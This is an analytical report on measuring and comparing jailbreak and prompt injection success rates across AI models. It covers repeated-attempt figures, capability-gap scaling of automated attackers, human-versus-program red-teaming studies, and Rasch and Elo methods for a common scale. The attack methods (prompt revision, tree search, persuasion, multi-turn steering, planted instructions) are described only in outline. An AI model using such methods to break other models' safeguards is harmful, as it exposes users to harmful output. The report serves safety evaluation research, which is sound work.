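Few developers publish how attack success rates on their models rise with repeated attempts. In spring 2026, VentureBeat compared the prompt injection results in four companies' safety documents. Anthropic gave rates at 1, 10 and 100 attempts on one benchmark, and at 1 and 200 attempts for coding and computer use. OpenAI gave a single score. Google and Meta gave no results for repeated attempts.

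Repeated attempts can raise an attack's success rate sharply. Anthropic reported that when Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable, 25 attempts would have pushed the rate without safeguards above 99%, so some scenarios must have been much harder than others.

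In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts against the same model failed, even without safeguards. The environment therefore made more difference than the safeguards did.

Later figures use different numbers of attempts. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that on a Gray Swan test with 15 attempts, the success rate fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. That comparison is fair, at least for those attacks and that number of attempts. The 2.0% and the 63.0% for Opus 4.5 do not show a thirtyfold fall in risk, because the earlier figure allowed 100 attempts and came from a different benchmark.

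Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model yet on an external prompt injection benchmark. OpenAI has since reported results over repeated attempts for GPT-6 Astra, but its tests used jailbreaks by attackers that adapt over several turns. The two companies' figures therefore differ in both the kind of attack and the number of attempts, and either difference could change which model looks safer.

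## How the capability of automated attackers changes the rate

Automated attackers aren't affected by boredom or pay as human red-teamers are, and testers can run the same program on every model. But the success rate still depends on how capable the program is. In the experiment on red-teaming instructions, for example, success rates rose when the researchers switched to a stronger attacking model.

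### Six hundred pairings

*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* provides the broadest evidence. Panfilov and colleagues tested more than 600 attacker-target pairings, drawn from 22 open-weight attackers and 29 targets, including closed models such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attackers used four methods: revising a single prompt, searching a tree of prompts, applying ready-made persuasion strategies, and steering a conversation over several turns. Each method got up to 25 tries at each of 50 HarmBench requests, and the researchers used the HarmBench classifier to judge every reply. For each pairing, they kept the success rate of the best method.

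More capable attackers succeeded more often. An attacker's average success rate across the targets rose roughly linearly with its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, with a rank correlation above 0.84. More capable targets were harder to break. The highest success rate any attacker achieved fell slowly as the target's score approached the strongest attacker's score of about 62%, and fell steeply above that.

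A jailbreak method can look more effective than it is when a strong model carries it out. Panfilov and colleagues found that the multi-turn attack generally did worse than tree search, although the paper that introduced it had reported very high success rates. They attribute those rates to that paper's use of GPT-4, a much stronger attacker than most of theirs.

An automated attacker also needs to recognise which of its prompts are working, especially when it can submit only one. In one experiment, researchers paired two fixed attackers with weaker and stronger models that scored their prompts. The success rate rose with the scoring model's ability when only the top-ranked prompt counted, but barely changed when all 25 tries counted.

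### The capability-gap model

To predict the success rate for a pairing, Panfilov and colleagues use a straight line on the log-odds scale:

log-odds of success = k × gap + b

gap = log-odds of attacker's test score − log-odds of target's test score

The gap is zero when the two models have the same score and negative when the target is more capable. Log-odds give a rise from 89% to 99% much more weight than one from 20% to 30% (2.5 against 0.5), because the last few mistakes are the hardest to eliminate. The slope k is the effect of the gap on the log-odds of success, and b is the log-odds of success when the gap is zero.

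The researchers fitted a line with its own k and b to each target. The differences in b support the view that a success rate mainly measures the target model. Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B have almost the same test score (21% and 22%), but b is −4.15 for Llama and 0.16 for Vicuna, so an attacker with the same score as its target would achieve about 2% of goals against Llama and 54% against Vicuna. Safety training probably explains most of that difference, since Llama 2 is known for refusing even harmless requests.

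If the slope k were the same for every target, the targets' order of difficulty would be the same for every attacker. The fitted slopes range from 0.92 to 2.31, and some of the lines cross. For an attacker with a test score of 20%, the lines predict a success rate of 39% against Qwen 2.5 14B and 32% against Qwen 2.5 32B. For an attacker with a score of 60%, they predict 88% and 97%, which makes the larger model the easier target. Each line is fitted to only 23 data points, so this particular reversal could be chance.

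### The forecast for human attackers

Panfilov and colleagues use the model to predict how well human red-teamers will do as targets improve. They use the median line across the targets, excluding four early Llama models that fit badly, and treat a human as an attacker with a fixed test score of 89.8%.

They give the median line as k = 1.73 and b = −0.79. But among the individual fits they report for the same set of targets, the median k is 1.45 and the median b is +1.23. This makes a large difference to the forecast:

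| Target's test score | Human success rate, published line | Human success rate, medians of individual fits |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 64% | 91% |
| 89.8% | 31% | 77% |
| 95% | 11% | 53% |
| 99% | 1% | 9% |

The −0.79 may actually be the gap at which attackers succeed half the time, in which case the figures in the two columns would be close. The higher figures also fit better with the finding that success falls only slowly until the target becomes more capable than the attacker. Both columns show human success declining, but against a target that scores 95%, people would succeed just over one time in ten by the lower figures and about half the time by the higher ones.

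The decline also depends on how the researchers define the gap. They tried four definitions, and the logarithm of the ratio of the two scores fitted slightly better than the difference in log-odds. By the ratio definition, a human at 89.8% would trail a target with a perfect score by only 0.11, which is less than the gap between models that score 60% and 52%, so the predicted success rate would hardly fall. The researchers chose log-odds because they expect it to work better near the top of the scale. That is reasonable, but none of their attackers scored above about 62%, so they can't tell from their data which definition is right for a human at 89.8%.

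The human score is an assumption. It matches the estimate of expert accuracy in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), which introduced MMLU, the easier test that MMLU-Pro was developed from. That estimate combines the scores of top exam candidates with educated guesses where no scores were available. Non-specialist workers from Mechanical Turk scored only 34.5% on the same test. If their score is used instead of the expert estimate, the published line predicts a human success rate of about 1%, rather than 64%, against a target that scores 80%.

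Real people don't seem to differ in that way. The remote workers in OpenAI's experiment, some with only a high school diploma, broke GPT-5-Mini in 36% of tasks, though the tasks were harmless and probably easier than HarmBench requests. People also learn from each success and reuse the trick on other requests, as Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge, so a fixed score describes them poorly.

The forecast covers 25 tries using the four kinds of attack in the study. It doesn't cover specialists with hours or weeks to spend, and AISI's experts were still breaking leading models in 2026. It is plausible that casual human attackers will succeed less often, as the forecast suggests, but the data are far too limited to predict that human red-teaming will stop working.

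### Other explanations for the trends

A knowledge test is an indirect measure of attacking skill. Capable models score higher on nearly every test, so almost any benchmark would correlate with attack success. The correlation was strongest for the social science parts of MMLU-Pro and weaker for science and engineering, so Panfilov and colleagues speculate that good attackers rely on psychological insight and persuasion. Part of the trend may also come from weak models failing to write their prompts in the required format, which the researchers counted as a failed attack.

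A target model's capability is hard to separate from its safety training, because developers' newer models tend to have more of both. The four early Llama models (all three sizes of Llama 2, and Llama 3 8B) help to separate the two. They had low test scores but were much harder to break than the trend predicts, so a target can be robust without being capable.

Results from human attackers also suggest that a target's capability matters less than its training. In the prompt injection competition with 464 participants, Dziemian and colleagues compared the attack success rate against each model with the model's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. The correlation across the 13 models was −0.31, which could easily be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on the test, but attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi.

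Uneven testing also weakens the evidence that success falls steeply against the most capable targets. To save money, Panfilov and colleagues didn't use the multi-turn or persuasion attacks on closed models, and they ran tree search against them only with the strongest attackers. Each pairing's result is the best of the attacks tried, so fewer attacks mean a lower result. The closed models were also the most capable targets, so they would have looked somewhat harder to break even if capability made no difference. Tree search and prompt revision were the best attacks overall, which limits the bias, but the multi-turn and persuasion attacks did relatively well on robust targets.

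The general pattern held on a second set of 50 requests, all unambiguously harmful. Every attacker had a higher success rate on these than on HarmBench, but more capable attackers still did better. The direction of the trends is therefore fairly certain, though the exact curve is less certain, particularly for the strongest targets. The fitted lines explain about 30% of the variation in success rates for o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 62% to 82% for the Qwen models.

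### People and programs on Crucible

Crucible is a public platform where people practise attacking AI systems, usually by trying to extract a hidden password. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla and colleagues at Dreadnode, which runs Crucible, analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges. Automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%.

These are shares of user-challenge pairs, where a pair is one user's whole effort on one challenge. A pair counts as a success if the user eventually solved the challenge, and as automated if the user ran a program at any point. Users tried 3.96 challenges each on average, which makes about 6,630 pairs, and the 347 automated pairs are 5.2% of those. The researchers describe the 5.2% sometimes as a share of users and sometimes as a share of attacks, but the numbers fit neither description.

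Automated attackers also made far more attempts. Mulla and colleagues report averages of 472.5 attempts for automated sessions and 8.0 for manual ones. Multiplied by the number of sessions, those averages give far more attempts than the platform recorded. Multiplied by the number of pairs, they give almost exactly the right total, so they are probably averages per pair:

| | Automated | Manual |
|---|---|---|
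| User-challenge pairs | 347 | about 6,280 |
| Success rate | 69.5% | 47.6% |
| Average attempts per pair | 472.5 | 8.0 |
| Attempts per solved challenge | about 680 | about 17 |

Automated attacks had a higher success rate than manual users but made 59 times as many attempts. Per attempt, manual users solved about 40 times as many challenges. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of the kind of attacker from the effect of the number of attempts. Studies avoid this problem when they give every attack the same number of calls.

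The researchers couldn't see directly who was running a program, so they first labelled sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual. They then used a classifier and language models to label the less obvious cases. Someone who tried three prompts and gave up would count as a manual failure, so the manual success rate partly reflects how many people gave up early.

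Users also chose whether to automate. Differences in the challenges they tried don't explain the gap in success rates. If manual users had tried the same mix of challenges as automated ones, their success rate would have been about 48%, almost the same as their actual rate. Differences in skill and persistence are harder to rule out, because people who can write an attack program probably know more about AI systems and care more about winning. The choice to automate also affects the comparison of times. Successful manual users were typically about five times as fast, but few people would write a program for a challenge they could solve by hand in five minutes.

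Users who relied only on programs solved 76.9% of their challenges, compared with 63.1% for those who mixed programs with manual work. People may have switched approaches because they were stuck, so the gap doesn't show that manual work reduces success.

Nasr and colleagues reached the opposite result in October 2025. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, their automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while human red-teamers succeeded in all of them. The human figure combines the results of more than 500 contest participants, so a case counted as a success if any one of them succeeded. Crucible's figures treat each user separately, and a program can outperform most individuals while succeeding in fewer cases than the whole group combined.

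### GPT-Red against human red-teamers

OpenAI announced an automated attacker in July 2026. The company's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the program succeeded in 84% of scenarios against GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. The scenarios came from the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, so these figures are for prompt injection rather than jailbreaks.

OpenAI trained GPT-Red by self-play. The attacker earned a reward when it made a defending model follow a planted instruction, and the defender earned one when it resisted and finished its task. Both improved during the training run, which was about as large as those OpenAI uses for its main models.

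The two sides of the comparison had the same target, GPT-5.1, and the same goals, in a copy of the competition that OpenAI built for its own use. None of the scenarios had appeared in GPT-Red's training. Several other things were unequal:

- Practice. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, explain that the program trained against earlier OpenAI models up to GPT-5.5. It had therefore practised on close relatives of GPT-5.1 and possibly on GPT-5.1 itself. The human participants didn't even know which company's model they were attacking.
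- Effort. OpenAI set GPT-Red to work on GPT-5.1. People could choose among 13 models and dozens of scenarios, and the top 50 participants accounted for about 88% of the activity. GPT-5.1 joined only in the competition's second wave and drew fewer attempts than any other model.
- Feedback. Both sides could see how the target responded and try again. But GPT-Red's tools could also return scores from judging models and the probabilities of the target's words, and it could write code to generate variations.

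The 13% may be the average success rate of individual human attacks, since Wallace and colleagues describe their comparison in terms of averages. It probably isn't the share of scenarios that the human participants broke between them, because that share was at least 32%. Dziemian and colleagues' collection of successful attacks has at most nine for each combination of model and scenario, so the 109 that worked on GPT-5.1 must come from at least 13 of the 41 scenarios. GPT-Red's 84% is still well above 32%, but by much less than the headline figures suggest.

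GPT-Red's 84% success rate comes partly from access to the target and partly from specialised training, as a comparison with GPT-5.5 shows. When GPT-5.5 had to write a single attack without trying it on the target first, it did about as well as the human red-teamers. Its success rate rose considerably when it could query the target repeatedly, but GPT-Red's was still higher.

GPT-Red also shows a limit of the capability-gap model. OpenAI started its training from GPT-5.5 and took steps to preserve that model's general abilities, so the two should score similarly on a knowledge test. The capability-gap model would therefore predict similar success rates for them. Panfilov and colleagues had warned that specially trained attackers might not fit the pattern, although the ones they knew of often did poorly against new targets.

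That training helped more on harder tasks. On ten tasks that involved getting a coding agent to leak data, GPT-5.5 kept pace with GPT-Red at first but stalled on the harder ones. A test with only easy tasks would have shown little difference between the two attackers.

Wallace and colleagues add that the result doesn't mean GPT-Red is generally better than people, because people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that it would not generate. In the comparison, OpenAI specified the scenario, the goal and where the attack would appear, but deciding those things is much of a human red-teamer's work.

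### When the attacker improves between tests

Companies often test each new model with the best attacker available at the time. The change in the success rate then combines the attacker's progress with the target's. The capability-gap model shows how misleading this can be. In an invented example, attackers and targets both improve from a test score of 50% to 70% in a year. With the published k and b, the predicted success rates are:

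| | Old target | New target |
|---|---|---|
| Old attacker | 31% | 9% |
| New attacker | 66% | 31% |

A company that tests the old target with the old attacker and the new target with the new attacker will report 31% both times. It may conclude that its safety work achieved nothing, although the old attacker's success rate would have fallen from 31% to 9%. The company's users might take a different view, since real attackers can get better tools too. For them, an unchanged 31% may be the more relevant figure. (A different value of b would change all four rates but would leave those two equal.)

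OpenAI's self-play experiments show the same effect. During one run, the attacker's success rate against a defender rose when it found a new strategy and dipped when the defender learned to resist it. Wallace and colleagues could have learned little about either side's progress from the rate alone, so they saved versions of both models from different stages of training and tested them against each other. Later attackers did better than earlier ones against nearly every version of the defender.

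When the same attacker is used on successive models, any change in the success rate comes from the models, but they may have been trained to resist that attacker. OpenAI ran the finished GPT-Red against its successive models, and the success rate on the competition scenarios fell with each release, to below 4% for GPT-5.6. But OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 on attacks written by GPT-Red, and several earlier models on attacks by GPT-Red's predecessors, so some of the decline may be resistance to this particular attacker.

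The size of the improvement depends on how familiar the attacks are. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails against 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, in which the attacker writes to the model itself. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 on indirect injections from scenarios and classes of attack kept out of training, the model resisted more than half of the attacks in each group and 89% in its best group. These attacks were harder than average because OpenAI had chosen ones that had already worked. The two results therefore aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that 0.05% is far too low an estimate for an unfamiliar attacker.

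There is also some evidence that the improvement extends beyond GPT-Red's attacks. When OpenAI replayed the human attacks from the competition, GPT-5.6 resisted all of them. But people wrote those attacks for older models and would presumably adapt if they faced GPT-5.6. GPT-Red also had less training in jailbreaks than in prompt injection, and AISI's experts reportedly still found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 before its release.

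## Putting rates from different studies on one scale

If one company reports that attackers broke its model 12% of the time and another reports 32%, statisticians have several ways to estimate how the two models would compare against the same attackers. All of them need details that most published results leave out, and some also assume that the effects of the attacker and the model on the success rate combine in a simple way.

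### Reweighting to a common population

The simplest method is to choose a population of attackers and average each model's success rates over it:

rate for the population = sum over attacker types of (type's share of the population × model's rate against that type)

In the opening example, model A had a lower overall rate than model B (11.6% to 32.2%) only because it faced fewer experts. If half of each model's attackers were novices and half were experts, A's rate would be 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 50% = 26%, and B's would be 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 40% = 20.5%. B would have the lower rate under any mix applied to both models, because its rate is lower in both groups. The mix only changes the gap, from 1 point if everyone is a novice to 10 points if everyone is an expert.

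Reweighting makes the result less precise. If the attempts in the example are independent, the gap of 5.5 points has a 95% margin of error of about 4 points. Most of that uncertainty comes from the 200 attempts by experts on model A, which were a fifth of the attempts on A but now get half the weight in its rate. If a study had no experts, reweighting can't estimate how often they would have succeeded.

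The same method works for attack goals, which Chouldechova and colleagues also want researchers to specify as a distribution. The MLCommons benchmark has 24 requests in each of eleven categories, so defamation counts as much as weapons of mass destruction. A reader who worries mainly about weapons can weight the categories differently if results are available for each one.

Reweighting adjusts only for differences that both studies recorded in the same way. Yu and colleagues let people rate their own expertise, while a security company might count someone as an expert only after ten years' experience. Averaging over "experts" in both studies would treat these groups as equally skilled.

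### The Rasch model

Schools have a similar problem when pupils sit different exams. The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch proposed a solution in 1960 that gives every pupil an ability and every question a difficulty. The log-odds of a correct answer are the ability minus the difficulty. A later extension, the many-facet Rasch model, allows further terms such as the severity of the examiner, as *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) explains. For jailbreaks, the equation could be

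log-odds of success = attacker skill − model resistance − goal difficulty

An attacker with a skill of 2, facing a resistance of 1.5 and a difficulty of 1.5, has log-odds of −1, or a 27% chance of success. An attacker with a skill of 3 would have a 50% chance.

When the same attacker pursues the same goal against two models, the attacker's skill and the goal's difficulty cancel out of the comparison, leaving only the difference in the models' resistance. Attacks by novices and experts should therefore show the same difference. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026) call this property specific objectivity in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*. If it held for jailbreaks, it would be largely right to say that a success rate mainly measures the model.

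To estimate the terms, researchers need the result of each attempt, labelled with the attacker, the model and the goal. The studies also need to share some attackers or at least one model. A shared list of goals isn't enough. If two studies both use HarmBench but have no attackers or models in common, adding 1 to the skill of every attacker and the resistance of every model in the second study would leave all the predicted success rates unchanged. Researchers therefore couldn't tell from the data whether the second study had better attackers and more resistant models than the first.

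Overall rates are a poor substitute for the results of individual attempts. Suppose attackers break one model 50% of the time, and a second model is 1 log-odds more resistant. If every goal is equally hard, they break the second model 27% of the time. But if the 50% is an average of 88% on easy goals and 12% on hard ones, the rates on the second model are 73% and 5%, which average 39%. The gap between the overall rates is only 0.45 log-odds. Two studies can therefore find different gaps between the same two models just because the goals in one vary more in difficulty.

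### Elo ratings and RedTeam Arena

Elo ratings, best known from chess, use the same equation without the term for goals. The log-odds that one player beats another equal the difference in their strengths. A player's rating is their strength multiplied by 400/ln 10, or about 174, plus a constant (*From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, 2026). An attacker whose odds of success are four times another's would be rated about 240 points higher.

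The traditional method updates both ratings after every game, so the final ratings depend heavily on the order of the games, according to *am-ELO* (2025). Researchers who already have all the results can avoid this by estimating all the ratings at once.

LMSYS's *RedTeam Arena* (2024) announced a website that applies the idea to jailbreaks. Players compete to make AI models say a "bad word". Arena's *An Open-Source, Community-driven Jailbreaking Platform* explains that the ratings treat each round as a game between a player and a combination of a model and a prompt. The site estimates one term for each player, model and prompt, which is very close to the three-term equation above. This takes far fewer rounds than rating every combination separately.

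A model's rating therefore accounts for its attackers' skill, unlike a plain success rate. But getting a model to swear is very different from getting its help with a weapon, and the site's operators regard easily persuaded models as more controllable rather than worse. Like Anthropic's analysis of its crowdworkers, the ratings use only one term for each person, so they can't be used to tell whether some attackers are especially effective against particular models.

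### Does one number per model fit?

*Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) tested the equation behind Elo on records of chess, tennis, Go and other games, and on people's votes between pairs of chatbots. Most of the data deviated from the equation by far more than chance would explain, but Elo still often predicted winners better than more complicated systems. A single rating per player can evidently be useful on average but wrong about particular pairs.

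Safety benchmarks don't fit the Rasch model well either. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, analysed the replies of up to 192 AI models to eight benchmarks, mostly made up of plain requests rather than jailbreaks. They compared the Rasch model with one that also gives each request a discrimination a:

log-odds of a safe reply = a × (model's safety − request's difficulty)

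A request with a higher *a* separates safer models from less safe ones more sharply. The Rasch model requires *a* to be the same for every request, but *a* varied about tenfold within each benchmark, and statistical tests rejected the Rasch model on all eight benchmarks. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) uses the more flexible version, which lets *a* vary, for the same reason. When *a* varies, the gap between two models depends on the request.

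Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also found that a single factor explained only 47% of the variance between models across the benchmarks, while three factors explained 77%. They interpret the three as strictness in refusing, truthfulness and harm that depends on context. More than one factor is unsurprising, since some of the benchmarks test truthfulness or the refusal of harmless requests. The split between AdvBench and HarmBench is more surprising, because both are lists of harmful requests. AdvBench was grouped with a health benchmark, and the researchers scored only those two of the eight benchmarks by text matching, so the scoring method may explain part of the split.

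The flexible version can separate models with nearly identical scores. On 1,000 attacks from Anthropic's 2022 exercise, 67 of 77 models replied safely more than 95% of the time, yet Spagliardi and colleagues estimated safety levels from 1.2 to 6.1 for those 67. The highest estimates are fragile because they depend on so few unsafe replies. A model that scored 99.9% gave a single unsafe reply, compared with 43 for a score of 95.7%, and one or two more would have lowered its estimate considerably.

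### A fixed scale for jailbreak prompts

Wang and colleagues have come closest to building a common scale for jailbreaks. They made test prompts from 875 harmful requests and 397 jailbreak building blocks, and sent each prompt 40 times to nine open-weight reference models. They kept the 293 prompts that at least one reference model resisted between 20% and 80% of the time. To place a new model on the scale, a tester keeps the difficulty of these prompts fixed and estimates only the new model's resistance.

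The scale hardly depended on which reference models went into it. When the researchers left out any one of the nine and refitted the equation, the order of the prompts barely changed (rank correlation of at least 0.992), and the omitted model's position moved by at most 0.034 log-odds.

However, three of five new models scored above the reference models' range of −0.76 to 1.05, the highest at about 3.6. The researchers can extend the scale by finding about 50 prompts that such a model resists roughly half the time. Adding these prompts lowered the estimate for the highest-scoring model to about 3.3.

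Prompts tailored to one model also fitted the scale badly. The researchers tried the same search on each of the nine reference models. For individual prompts, the equation's predictions were typically off by 16 to 34 percentage points, compared with about 8 from chance alone. In the worst case, the equation predicted that a model would resist 83% of the time on prompts chosen because it had resisted them about half the time. A search aimed at one model finds prompts that work unusually well on that model, and skilled attackers also find such prompts.

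According to *Rating the Raters* (2026), supporters of Rasch's approach require the data to fit the equation, rather than changing the equation to fit the data. If an exam question doesn't fit the equation, a test designer can therefore rewrite or drop it with little loss to the exam. But dropping a jailbreak that works unusually well against one model could hide that model's most serious weakness.

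### Linking two studies through an anchor

Most published studies give only overall rates. If two studies tested one model in common, a reader can use it as an anchor:

| | Anchor model | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 30% | 50% | Not tested |
| Study 2 | 60% | Not tested | 60% |

B is the harder target, although its published rate is higher than A's. The attackers in study 2 were also more successful against the anchor than those in study 1. On the log-odds scale, A is 0.85 easier to break than the anchor (0 compared with −0.85), and B is exactly as hard as the anchor. We would therefore expect the attackers in study 1 to break B 30% of the time, and those in study 2 to break A 78% of the time.

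All four rates add sampling error to the estimate. With each rate measured on 200 goals, the 95% interval for the gap of 0.85 runs from about 0.3 to 1.4. The error grows quickly if attackers almost always or almost never break the anchor, so a good anchor has a success rate in the middle.

The studies should also use the same goals, judge and number of attempts, because an anchor doesn't reliably correct for differences in these. For example, if a single attempt has a 1% chance of success against the anchor and a 10% chance against another model, allowing 30 independent attempts at each goal widens the gap between the two models from 2.4 to 4.2 log-odds.

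Maple and colleagues grade models in the MLCommons benchmark by dividing each model's rate of harmful replies by that of a fixed reference model. A ratio of 0.5 or less earns "Very Good", and a ratio of 3 or more earns "Poor". When rates are low, this ratio is close to the odds ratio and easier to explain. At higher rates, its range is limited. If the reference model gives harmful replies 40% of the time, the ratio can't exceed 2.5, so no model can be graded "Poor". The grades also depend on how well the reference model resists the particular attacks used. If it is unusually weak against them, every other model will look better.

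For that reason, a model that testers used to develop their attacks makes a bad anchor. The anchor also has to be exactly the same model in both studies. That is easiest to guarantee with an open-weight model, since a company can change a hosted one without notice. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues suggest checking a hosted model by sending it a fixed set of requests and comparing its replies with stored replies from the original.

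### Where the link fails

An anchor can give a badly wrong estimate when the two studies use different kinds of attack. In the tests by He and colleagues, gpt-oss-120b was 2.1 log-odds harder to break than GPT-4o under prompt revision but 0.7 log-odds easier under random variation. Suppose one study had reported the prompt revision results for both models, and another had reported only the 54.5% success rate of random variation against GPT-4o. Using GPT-4o as the anchor would give a predicted success rate of about 13% for random variation against gpt-oss-120b, but the measured rate was 71.0%.

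A single resistance score for gpt-oss-120b can't fit both results. Averaging the two would put it 0.7 above GPT-4o, which is wrong by 1.4 for each kind of attack, or a factor of four in the odds.

The gaps in difficulty between models are fairly repeatable when the kind of attack stays the same. Across two lists of requests and two attacking models, gpt-oss-120b was 1.4 to 2.3 harder to jailbreak than GPT-4o under prompt revision. Under random variation, it was 0.6 to 0.8 easier. An anchor may therefore work well between two studies that both use prompt revision.

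With a single anchor, a reader couldn't detect the failure from the published rates. In the example with models A and B, the studies supply four rates and the equation has four unknowns (the strength of each group of attackers, and the resistance of A and of B relative to the anchor), so it fits perfectly even if it is wrong. A second anchor provides a check. If both studies had also tested Llama 3.1 8B, the odds of success against that model would have been six times as high with random variation as with prompt revision, whereas against GPT-4o they were a third as high. That disagreement would have told a reader not to link the studies.

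### Resistance as a profile

The alternative is to give each model a separate resistance for each kind of attack. The figures below compare the two gpt-oss models with GPT-4o on HarmBench, in log-odds. A positive number means the model is harder to break than GPT-4o.

| Kind of attack | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Random variation | −2.3 | −0.7 |
| A language model revises one prompt | +1.7 | +2.1 |
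| Tree search | +1.4 | +3.0 |
| Ready-made templates | −0.1 | +0.5 |

The larger gpt-oss model is harder to break than the smaller one under all four attacks, by roughly 0.5 to 1.5 units. Each model would be a better anchor for the other than GPT-4o is, which suggests choosing an anchor from the same family where possible.

Even models trained the same way can have different weaknesses. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) studied small models that had the same pretraining data and safety training but different random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the data. Of 91 jailbreak templates, the one that worked best against one model also worked best against its counterpart in only 27% of pairs. The figure was 67% when the models shared a pretraining run and differed only in the seed for the later training.

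The researchers then removed the average strength of each template and the average difficulty of each request, leaving the effects of particular template-request combinations. These effects were far more similar between models from the same pretraining run than between models from different runs. The three-term equation omits them, but they probably matter less for overall rates, because the prompts that worked best on one model still worked about 93% as often on models from another run on the same data. The models had at most a billion parameters, and it is unknown whether large commercial models vary as much.

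Models that accept images also differ in which changes to an attack affect them most. According to *MMJailBench* (2026), rewording the request changed the success rate by more than 80 percentage points for some models, while others were more sensitive to a change in what carried the instruction.

A reader who needs a single number can still average the rates in the profile, weighted by a stated mix of attacks. Here, unlike in the example of novices and experts, the mix determines which model has the lower average. If some attackers use random variation and the rest use prompt revision, GPT-4o has the lower average when more than about 74% use random variation. Below that share, gpt-oss-120b does.

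### What studies should report

When Maple and colleagues prepared the MLCommons benchmark, they couldn't always reproduce the success rates in the papers that had introduced the attacks. They blame different definitions of success, different judges and settings, and the older models in the original papers, which may have been easier to break. Better reporting wouldn't remove these differences, but it would let readers adjust for some of them. A minimum list would include:

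| Item | What to report | Can researchers repair it later? |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Number, experience and tools; for a program, its version and settings | Often for programs; for people, only by asking them |
| Recruitment | Where the attackers came from, and how many dropped out | Rarely |
| Pay | The payment rule and the amounts paid | The record, yes; its effect on effort, no |
| Instructions | The full text and any spoken advice | The text, if someone kept it |
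| Budget | Limits on attempts, time and money, and how much each attacker used | Use, from logs with times; limits, from the rules |
| Success curve | Share of goals achieved after each attempt or hour | Yes, up to the budget used |
| Judge errors | True and false positive rates for each model and kind of attack | Yes, from saved replies |
| Results per attacker | Attempts and successes on each model and goal | Yes, if the logs have anonymous identifiers |

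Results for each attacker are probably the most useful data for putting rates on one scale. Other researchers can use them to fit a Rasch model or to recalculate a rate without its most successful attackers. If they also know the attackers' experience, they can reweight the results.

Instructions are easy to publish, and Feffer and colleagues argue that they are part of the method. But some researchers withhold them to prevent misuse, and organisers of in-person exercises may give clarifications that are not included in the final report.

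When the attacker is a program, its settings matter as much as its name. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) found that success rates varied substantially with an attack's settings, and they want papers to report that variation alongside the rate. A price in dollars also depends on the attacker's method. Timm and colleagues calculate one price for an attacker who first screens candidate jailbreaks cheaply and another for one who tests every candidate in full.

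Researchers can sometimes recover a missing detail from logs. *ACEA* (2026) describes an automated attack platform that had not recorded which AI model each target was. The researchers later identified all four targets by matching the times of the runs to a separate request log. Another model's name appeared in no run file, and the paper leaves it out.

Researchers can rescore saved replies with a different judge. Nguyen and colleagues point out that judges must score the same replies to be compared fairly. Researchers whose studies used different judges could therefore exchange replies and score them all with one judge. This works less well if the attack stopped at its first success. If a stricter judge rejects that success, nobody knows whether a later attempt would have worked. Rescoring also can't correct the results of an attack that used the original judge's scores to choose its next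 prompt, because a different judge would have led it to try different prompts.

Measuring the judge's errors for each model takes a lot of human labelling. Maple and colleagues had 859 labelled replies from 12 models and 10 attacks, about seven for each model-attack pair. Estimating a false positive rate of 10% to within 5 points takes about 140 harmless replies. The team later added two attacks that had no labelled replies, so the judge's accuracy on those was unknown.

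If the attacker was a program, researchers can add a missing anchor years later, provided they still have the program and the anchor's weights. This is much harder with human red-teamers, because the same people will have learned new techniques in the meantime.
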